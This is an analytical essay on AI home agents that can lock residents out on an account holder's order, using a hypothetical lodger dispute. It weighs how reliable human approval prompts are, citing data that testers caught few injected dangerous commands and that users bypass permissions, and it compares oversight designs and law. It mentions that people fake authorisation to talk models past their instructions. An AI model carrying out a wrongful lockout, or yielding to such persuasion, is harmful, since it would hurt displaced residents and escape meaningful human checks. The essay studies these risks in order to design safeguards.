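That figure alone doesn't prove that they are careless, because a careful user will also approve nearly all commands if nearly all are harmless. To find out whether people notice a harmful one, Anthropic had a research vendor give coding work to 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50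 or more earlier prompts.

Anthropic published these numbers to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, so it had a commercial reason to make human review look poor. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with no project of their own to lose, and might have been more careful at home. But the difference between 13.6 and 89 per cent is so large that the setting is unlikely to explain nearly all of it. OpenAI has seen similar behaviour in its own coding tool. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that users approve commands they don't fully understand because they lack expertise, are tired of reviewing, or both.

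Many people also turn off permission requests. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have bypassed all permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for the tool that runs shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed. Maya might click "don't ask again" when the agent asks to delete the cleaner's old code. If the setting covered all codes, the agent could later delete Daniel's without asking her.

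### Why Maya might approve a lockout

Prompting Maya about every lamp and parcel would train her to tap without reading, much as the testers paid less attention as a session went on. A more accurate agent could make this worse. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people have less reason to make an effort as an AI becomes more accurate, so they can perform worse with a better system. If the agent has been right about the heating for six months, Maya will probably assume it is also right about Daniel.

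The agent also words the question that Maya answers. "Secure the front door for the night?" and "Lock Daniel out while it's freezing?" could describe the same act. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the AI's grades influenced the professionals' choices even after the researchers accounted for the applicants' characteristics, which the professionals could see for themselves. A label can therefore influence people who already have the facts, and Maya may not have all of them.

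Time pressure probably matters too, though the evidence is weaker because neither the Joint Research Centre nor Anthropic reported comparing people who had more time with people who had less. Programmers often receive prompts in the middle of other work. Maya might get hers in a meeting, an hour before the deadline she gave the agent. She might answer in two seconds, and the agent couldn't tell whether she had thought about it.

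The most serious omission is Daniel's side. In Anthropic's test, a programmer who read the prompt could see that the command was dangerous. "Remove Daniel's passcode?" doesn't include the facts that make removing it dangerous. Professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed thought they were most useful when they judged an applicant's particular situation. Maya has little to judge if the prompt leaves out Daniel's situation.

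Maya may also read every word, understand that Daniel will spend the night outside, and approve. More attention would have helped the programmers, who didn't want to run a dangerous command, but it may not protect Daniel, because Maya wants him to leave. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews saw themselves as representing their employers, and they put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Maya is representing herself, so she has even less reason to take Daniel's side.

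### Blame without control

A person who approves an AI's action can be blamed for it even when she barely controls the system. Suppose the agent asks Maya at eleven at night, "Apply recommended guest settings?", and she taps yes from bed. The settings delete every temporary code, including Daniel's. The company's designers chose the settings and the wording of the question, but its log shows Maya's name, the time and the word "approved", so she appears to have decided to lock him out.

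The Zurich experiments suggest that people might accept this account. The losers mostly punished the player who made the final choice and largely forgave the one who had set it up. Bartling and Fischbacher found that the best predictor of punishment was how much a player's action had raised the probability of the unfair result. This is a sensible measure in a game whose rules everyone knows. Maya's tap raised the probability of a lockout from almost nothing to near certainty, but she did not know she was approving a lockout. A fair measure of blame would have to include what she understood and whether she could easily have found out more.

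Maya can also use the software as an excuse. If she told the agent to get Daniel out and approved each step, she may still tell him that "the system did it". Laura Mack, the Raleigh tenant, says a leasing agent gave her a similar explanation. An approval log would expose Maya if she was lying, but judging her by it would be unfair if she had not understood the prompt. Anyone assigning responsibility therefore needs to see the prompt as well as her answer.

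### When review improves decisions

People sometimes catch a machine's mistakes. The Parliament Magazine gives the examples of child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's bad advice and drivers who took over when their autonomous cars were getting into danger. Users of ChatGPT have also spotted many of its factual errors. In each case, people had some way to check the machine's output against other evidence, such as what a driver can see on the road or what a social worker may know about the family.

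Programmers also look harder at plans than at commands. They approve nearly every command, but Anthropic found that they reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents to them. People may engage more with a plan because it describes what the agent intends to do in terms they care about. Some rejections may just be requests for a different approach, but even those show that somebody has read the plan.

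Experience seems to change how people supervise an agent as well as how much. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports figures from an earlier Anthropic study of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was more than 40 per cent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that the same experienced users also interrupted the agent more often when something seemed wrong. They may have switched from checking each step to watching for trouble, rather than simply paying less attention. This works for code that a programmer can stop and repair, but less well for a lockout, because nobody may notice the problem until Daniel is already locked out and knocking on the window.

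Human review can also make an AI's output worse. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* finds that people rely on AI both too much and too little, and sometimes introduce errors into accurate or fair output. People working with an AI rarely do better than the AI alone. When the AI has more knowledge than they do, its help may slightly improve their decisions.

In a housing dispute, the agent will often have less information than Maya. It may have no record of the evening she told Daniel he could stay until he found a job. Like the social worker who knows the family, Maya can prevent a mistake that no software could detect from her account, if she is honest and paying attention. Her review is therefore most useful when the agent has misunderstood her, and least useful when she is in the wrong and the agent has understood her perfectly.

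### What a study of households would have to measure

The experiments described here didn't put anyone's home at risk, so they can't show how often an account holder would use an agent to force another adult out. A study of that question would need to compare what people ask an agent to do with what they would do by hand. Researchers could describe the same dispute to all participants and have some operate a simulated lock themselves, some give an agent exact orders, and others give it only a goal. If the group that gave only a goal caused more lockouts, this would support the comparison between Maya's order and the dial.

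To test approval, the researchers would have to include justified actions as well as wrongful ones. Someone who refuses everything will stop every wrongful lockout, but will also let a dangerous ex-partner keep his code. A simple measure of whether people can tell the two apart is

$$D = P(\text{approve} \mid \text{justified}) - P(\text{approve} \mid \text{wrongful})$$

D is zero when people approve wrongful actions as often as justified ones, however carefully they seem to read, and one when they make no mistakes. In the Claude Code figures, users approved 97 per cent of ordinary prompts and testers approved 86.4 per cent of the dangerous ones, which gives a very rough estimate for D of about 0.11. This is only an illustration, because the two groups were different people doing different work, and a few of the ordinary prompts may have been dangerous too.

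In a household study, the researchers would also have to decide which lockouts were justified. They could write cases that the lease or court order settles, and have housing lawyers check them. They should leave some of these facts out of the prompt to see whether participants look for them. They should also ask participants afterwards what they thought would happen to Daniel, to distinguish those who misunderstood the action from those who understood it and wanted it. Varying the number of earlier prompts, the wording and the time allowed would show which matters most.

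Simulations would still miss the fear, dependence and old quarrels of a real home, and researchers could not ethically lock people out at random. They could instead follow households that already use such agents, recording how long anyone was locked out or left without heating, whether that person had a chance to object, and whom they blamed. Researchers would need consent from everyone who lives there, not just the account holder, and would have to interview each resident separately, because someone afraid of the account holder may not answer honestly in front of them.

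## Ways to keep a human decision before the act

An approval prompt is the easiest way to require a human decision before the AI cancels Daniel's door code on Maya's order. But designers can also involve people other than Maya in the decision, or require more than a tap on a phone. They have at least seven options, which differ mainly in who decides and whether Daniel can do anything before he loses access.

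### Withholding the power

The simplest design never gives the agent the power to shut out a resident. The door always opens from inside, and nobody can revoke a resident's access remotely. The agent can lock up at night, because Daniel's code still lets him in. The manufacturer makes this decision in advance for every home, so Daniel is protected even if he never looks at his phone. If Maya has the right to remove him, she must do it at the door or through a court.

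This design needs narrower permissions than many products have offered. *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)* (He, Golla and colleagues, 2018) proposed controlling access to each action a device can perform, rather than to the device as a whole. At the time, the Nest thermostat gave a second user access to either all its functions or none. In 2026, Google still bundles permissions. According to its *Get started with Gemini for Home features*, a single opt-in covers every eligible device in the home, including those added later.

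The block belongs in the lock maker's system rather than the model's instructions, because people can persuade a model to ignore its instructions. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models in simulated workplaces where people with different levels of authority shared an assistant. In one task, the model had to guard confidential records from people who sometimes faked their authorisation. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 out of 100 for privacy in the first round of conversation but 91.1 by the tenth. Yang and colleagues recommend authorisation checks outside the model.

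Someone still has to keep the list of residents. If Maya can edit it, she can take Daniel off the list and then delete his code. If she can't, an ex-partner who moved out in March may still have a working code in October.

### The agent prepares and a person acts

The agent could instead look up how much notice Daniel is due and draft the message, but leave Maya to send it and delete the code herself. This gives Daniel no new rights, though he can at least reply to a person.

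The die-rolling experiments offer some support for this design, because participants were far more honest when they reported each number themselves than when they gave a program a goal. But the agent can prepare so much that Maya has almost nothing left to do. If it opens the right screen and highlights "Remove passcode", she is back to tapping a prompt. A designer could make her write the message to Daniel in her own words, which would take a few minutes and might make her think about him. The design doesn't work in an emergency if she is asleep.

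### A prompt that asks for reasons

*SHACR* (2026) describes a system that finds conflicts between a building's automation rules, explains their causes and suggests repairs, but changes nothing until a user explicitly approves. The design does not assume that any occupant is hostile, which is reasonable when two rules conflict over a thermostat. Maya's order is different because the conflict is between her and Daniel.

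A better prompt for a consequential action would require Maya to explain why Daniel has to leave, when she gave him notice, and where he will sleep. It would also show her any facts the agent has found that count against her. Maya would still decide, and Daniel could do nothing beforehand, but he could later use her answers as evidence.

She can lie, or type "he knows". Frequent prompts would also become routine, so the agent should ask for reasons only before consequential actions. The Claude Code testers only had to approve or refuse each command, so their results don't show whether giving reasons would have made them more careful.

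### Notice, a wait and a way to object

California already has a rule like this for cars. Some dealers who finance the cars they sell install a device that can stop the engine from starting if the buyer misses payments. The California Legislature's *AB 265* (2015) describes an earlier rule under which the dealer had to promise a warning at least 48 hours before using the device. The current version, reproduced by FindLaw, adds an earlier warning, sent five days ahead to buyers who pay weekly and ten days ahead to everyone else. The dealer must let the buyer choose how to receive warnings. In an emergency, the buyer must be able to start the car for at least 24 hours after the dealer first disables it.

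A home agent could follow the same pattern by telling Daniel what Maya had asked for and when it would happen, reminding him two days before, and giving him an emergency code that works for a day afterwards. The car rule gives the buyer time but no way to object, so a home version would also have to let Daniel object.

Someone other than Maya would have to consider Daniel's objection, because otherwise it would go only to the person who wants him out. A lock maker could employ reviewers, but they would know little about the household. If an objection stopped the agent permanently, Daniel would have a veto. He might also miss the warning, and his silence would not count as valid consent.

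Current products offer less than this. Google notifies people when someone removes them from a home in its app, but its instructions mention no waiting period and no way to object.

### A second approver or a court order

The agent could refuse to act until a second person agrees. Maya and Daniel might choose a mutual friend for this role when Daniel moves in. If Maya chooses alone, she will probably pick someone who takes her side, and even a fair-minded friend may assume she has already checked the facts.

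A court order is stronger evidence because a judge has considered the case, often after hearing from both people. But a host doesn't need a court's approval to end a weekend visit, so an agent that required an order for every removal would let a guest stay indefinitely. The agent would also have to recognise forged and expired orders.

California accepts a broader range of documents from survivors of abuse. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 50* (2025) lets a survivor ask the company that manages a device account to end an abuser's access. She must provide evidence of the abuse, such as a protective order, a police report or a signed affidavit from a social worker, but no one needs to have been convicted. She must also show that she has exclusive legal possession or control of the device. The company then has two business days to cut off the abuser or explain how she can reset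 the device without a password. Local News Matters reports that the law covers smart locks and home cameras and took effect on 1 January.

### Shared control among residents

Under shared control, the agent takes a consequential action only if every affected resident agrees. So Daniel can refuse, as long as he counts as a resident.

Weijia He and colleagues surveyed 425 people in the United States about who should be able to do what in a smart home. Each participant was given one of 22 actions and decided whether a spouse, a teenager, a young child, a visiting relative, a babysitter and a neighbour should be able to do it always, sometimes or never. On average across the actions, 93.5 per cent would always allow a spouse, and many said that partners should be equal. The main exception was deleting a lock's activity log, which only 68.4 per cent would always let a spouse do. A limit on deleting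 the log would be sensible for home agents too, since it may be Daniel's only evidence of a lockout.

The study is less informative about Daniel himself. Participants all answered as the person in charge of the home, none as the babysitter. The six relationships did not include a lodger, tenant or ex-partner. The 22 actions included adding a user but not removing one.

In today's products, even residents with equal permissions don't share control. Google lets any "Admin" remove anyone else from the home, including another Admin, so in a dispute between two Admins, whoever acts first can remove the other. When someone leaves a home in the app, the others lose access to the locks, thermostats and cameras that person set up. According to Netatmo's *Home member who doesn't have control*, only the person who installed its smart lock gets control automatically, and everyone else has to ask that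 person for it. A household member without control can still delete a guest's invitation to use the lock.

Researchers have begun to build agents that mediate between residents. In *Plural Voices, Single Agent*, Chandra and Navneet (2025) tested a prototype with 36 participants from three families. In one trial at midnight, a child wanted to play, one adult wanted to celebrate, another needed quiet, and an older relative wanted everything switched off. The agent gave each of them a reply intended to avoid a family argument. The results deserve little weight because the study was small and the paper reports its safety-violation rate inconsistently, as 0 per cent in the abstract and 1.5 per cent in the introduction. The trial also differs from Daniel's case because a household can compromise over noise, for example by using headphones, but not over whether he sleeps in the house tonight.

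### Short measures that expire

In the last design, the agent acts first but only briefly, then hands over to a person. It might suspend an outsider's code for 15 minutes while it wakes Maya and calls the emergency services. Maya or a call handler makes the next decision, and Daniel can explain himself to them.

*HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that does part of what this requires. It gives home agents "actuation leases", which are temporary permissions to operate a device, and rejects outdated or unauthorised commands before the device moves. But the effects of an agent's actions can remain after its permission ends. If the agent deletes Daniel's code during a one-minute permission, the code is still gone an hour later. The agent should therefore suspend codes instead of deleting them, and the suspension should also expire.

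If nobody has answered after 15 minutes, the code should work again for a resident who is locked out. It should stay blocked if the person outside is a non-resident whom a court has ordered to stay away, because otherwise he could just wait on the step. Whether a measure should expire therefore depends on who it affects, and the agent may be wrong about that.

*S5-SHB Agent* (2026) takes a less cautious approach. It divides a home's work among several software agents, and the safety agent's commands always override conflicting commands from the others. That rule makes sense when there is smoke, but if the safety agent misjudged a danger and locked a door, the rule would also block another agent's command to open it.

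### How the designs fit the four views

The table assumes the narrow version of the consent view, which restricts only the agent and lets it carry out a court order.

| Design | Consent of the affected adult | Whatever the owner may do | A human must decide | The agent may act alone to protect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power withheld | Yes | No, because Maya can't delegate some lawful acts | Yes | Partly, since the agent can still call for help |
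| Agent prepares, person acts | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Prompt that asks for reasons | No | Yes, for lawful acts | Only if Maya really considers the case | No |
| Notice, wait and objection | No, because silence is not consent | Partly, with a delay | Yes, if somebody considers the objection | No |
| Second approver | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Court order | Yes | Partly, since some lawful acts need no order | Yes | No |
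| Shared control | Yes, for residents | No | Yes | No |
| Short measures that expire | Not at first | No | Only after the handover | Yes |

No design in the table satisfies all four views, but a home agent could use different designs for different acts. For example, it might be able to suspend an outsider's code for a few minutes in an emergency but have no power to delete a resident's code.

### The lodger under three designs

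Suppose Daniel is a lodger in England who shares Maya's kitchen and pays her £140 every Monday. On a Tuesday afternoon in January, she tells the agent to get him out by that night.

Maya therefore owes Daniel reasonable notice but doesn't need a court order. Reasonable notice usually means one rental period, according to the British government's *Your lodger's tenancy type*, and it doesn't have to be in writing. According to *Rent a room in your home*, once the notice period ends she can change the locks on his rooms even if his things are still inside, but she must give them back. The agent can't work out the date from a calendar alone, because there are no set rules about what is reasonable, according to Cherwell District Council's *Help for tenants facing eviction and harassment*. It can depend on how long Daniel has lived there and how quickly Maya needs someone else to move in.

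**The agent is not given the power to remove a resident.** It tells Maya this and says that Daniel is probably due about a week's notice. It drafts a message, which Maya sends. Daniel stays another week, and the following Tuesday Maya changes the code at the keypad. If she is too angry to wait, she can still lock him out by hand tonight without the agent's help, and the agent can't stop her.

**The agent asks for reasons.** It asks Maya when she gave notice. If she admits that she hasn't, the agent suggests next Tuesday instead. But she may lie and write that Daniel is a guest whom she told to leave weeks ago. When the agent asks about the £140 payments, she says they are for groceries. The agent can't disprove this, so it deletes the code at nine o'clock. Daniel is locked out that night, though he may later show her answers to the council.

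**Daniel gets notice and can object.** Five minutes after Maya's order, he receives a message saying that she wants his code to stop working at noon next Tuesday. He objects that she agreed last month to let him start paying monthly. If he is right, he is probably due a month's notice, and a reviewer can ask Maya and choose a new date. Without a reviewer, the agent either ignores him or leaves his code on indefinitely, which would give him more protection than the law does.

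Daniel might have objected instead that he has his own kitchen and bathroom. *Ending the agreement* explains that an occupier with basic protection must get at least four weeks' written notice, and that the landlord needs a court order if the occupier stays. A mistake about who uses which bathroom could therefore turn a lawful lock change into an illegal eviction.

The three designs give similar results when Maya is honest. They differ most when she lies, because only the third lets Daniel correct her before he loses his code.

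### When a check is worth its delay

Checks also delay people who are in the right. A simple test compares the two costs. A check is worth having if

$$p \times q \times L > (1-p) \times D$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a request is wrongful, $q$ is the share of wrongful requests that the check catches, $L$ is the harm of a wrongful lockout, and $D$ is the harm of delaying a rightful lockout. The left side is the average harm the check prevents per request, and the right side is the harm from the delays it causes.

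Suppose, using invented numbers, that one request in ten is wrongful, a wrongful lockout does £10,000 of harm, and delaying a rightful one costs £200. If the check catches a share $q$ of wrongful requests, it prevents an average of £1,000 × $q$ of harm per request. The delays cost an average of 0.9 × £200, or £180, so the check is worthwhile only if it catches more than 18 per cent of wrongful requests.

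The testers in the Claude Code experiment refused 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands. A check that caught the same share of wrongful lockouts would fail this test if it cost £200 in delay. But a prompt takes seconds, so its delay costs much less than that of a week's notice. Each design needs its own values:

| Check | $q$ | $D$ | Harm prevented per request | Cost of delay per request | Net benefit |
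|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that asks for reasons | 0.15 | £2 | £150 | £1.80 | £148.20 |
| A week's notice with an objection | 0.70 | £200 | £700 | £180 | £520 |
| Proof of a court order | 0.95 | £2,000 | £950 | £1,800 | −£850 |

On these numbers, the prompt is worth having even though it misses most wrongful requests. The notice works better. The court order catches the most wrongful requests but causes too much delay.

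The result is sensitive to $p$, which nobody has measured. With the original values of $L$ and $D$, even a perfect check fails if fewer than about 2 per cent of requests are wrongful. $q$ should count only the lockouts that the check prevents. If half the people it stops then delete the code by hand, a $q$ of 0.70 falls to 0.35.

The most urgent requests can also be lost in an average. If Maya is hiding from a violent ex-partner, a delay might cost £20,000 or far more, and $q$ would have to exceed 18, but it can't be more than 1. A designer should therefore apply the test separately to different kinds of request, as far as the agent can tell them apart.

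### Why some people would reject the test

Suppose a check catches only 10 per cent of wrongful requests and the other numbers stay the same. Out of 1,000 requests, 100 are wrongful and the check stops ten of them, which prevents £100,000 of harm. It also delays the 900 rightful requests, at a cost of £180,000. According to the test, the designer should remove the check.

Ten more people would then be wrongly locked out to save 900 others some trouble. Someone who holds that rights may not be traded will object that the people who benefit aren't the ones locked out. If Daniel has a right to be in his room, small benefits to strangers don't cancel it, however many strangers there are. It would also be odd for him to lose the protection of the check because account holders had become busier.

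Yang and colleagues describe an agent that serves several people with a formula that helps to show where the disagreement lies. In simplified form, the agent chooses the action $a$ that gives

$$\max_{a} \sum_{i} w_i\,U_i(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad a \in \mathcal{F}$$

$U_i$ is how good the action is for person $i$, $w_i$ is how much that person counts, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of actions that the rules permit. Under the cost test, Daniel's access to his home is part of the sum, so a large enough benefit to others can outweigh it. A defender of rights would protect his access in the rules, and then no benefit to others could justify the lockout. She could still use the cost test to choose among permitted designs, for example to decide whether reviewers should answer objections in two days or three.

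Her claim is more plausible if the right is to a fair decision before the lockout. She can't demand that nobody ever loses a home wrongly, because courts make mistakes too. But Maya also has rights, and if a delay exposes her to violence, we can't decide whose right should take priority just by refusing to trade one person's rights for another's.

### When an objection warns an abuser

Giving Daniel notice is dangerous if he is the ex-partner. When he reads that his code will stop working on Tuesday, he also learns that Maya is cutting him off and that he has until then to use it.

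Under California's law, the company may not tell the abuser that it has ended his access or tell him about any new account the survivor creates. It also may not require approval from anyone else who has access. The company relies on the survivor's documents instead of giving the abuser a chance to object. If she instead uses the ordinary button in Google's app to remove him from the home, he gets a notification.

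But secrecy also prevents an innocent person from correcting a false claim before losing access. A police report may record only that someone alleged abuse. The exclusive possession requirement gives a lodger some protection, since Maya would struggle to show that only she uses a front-door lock he opens every day. But the requirement also excludes many survivors who still live with their abuser, unless they first get a court order that gives them the home or the device.

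Two business days is also a long time. If Maya sends her request on Friday night, the company may not act until Tuesday. Keeping the ex-partner's code suspended over the weekend could cover the gap if he is named in a current court order. If he has a good answer, he could give it to the company afterwards without learning anything new about Maya.

The company's other option is a reset that needs no password, so anyone who can reach the device can use it. A survivor can use it to shut out an abuser who has left, but an abuser who is home alone can also use it to remove her access to the lock while she is at work.

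### When one resident can block another's safety

Shared control has a similar weakness because it gives a dangerous resident a veto. If both residents must agree before the agent cancels a door code, an abuser can keep his code working by refusing. He can also block a new camera at the front door.

The system could require both residents' agreement only for acts that take something away from either of them. Each resident could then leave the house, call for help or restore their own door code without asking the other, but neither could delete the lock's log alone.

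Deciding who can admit visitors is harder. If either resident can turn a visitor away, an abuser can isolate his partner further by keeping her sister out, but if either can let anyone in, he can invite a friend who frightens her. Letting each resident admit their own visitors, except anyone a court has ordered to stay away, seems the lesser risk, though it won't protect her from a friend of his who isn't under a court order.

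The hardest case is when the dangerous person is a man who lives in the home. If Maya could use the agent to lock him out on her word alone, he could do the same to her. Under shared control, the agent could still unlock an exit for her, call the police and keep a record for the court, but she might have to spend the night somewhere else while he stayed in the house.
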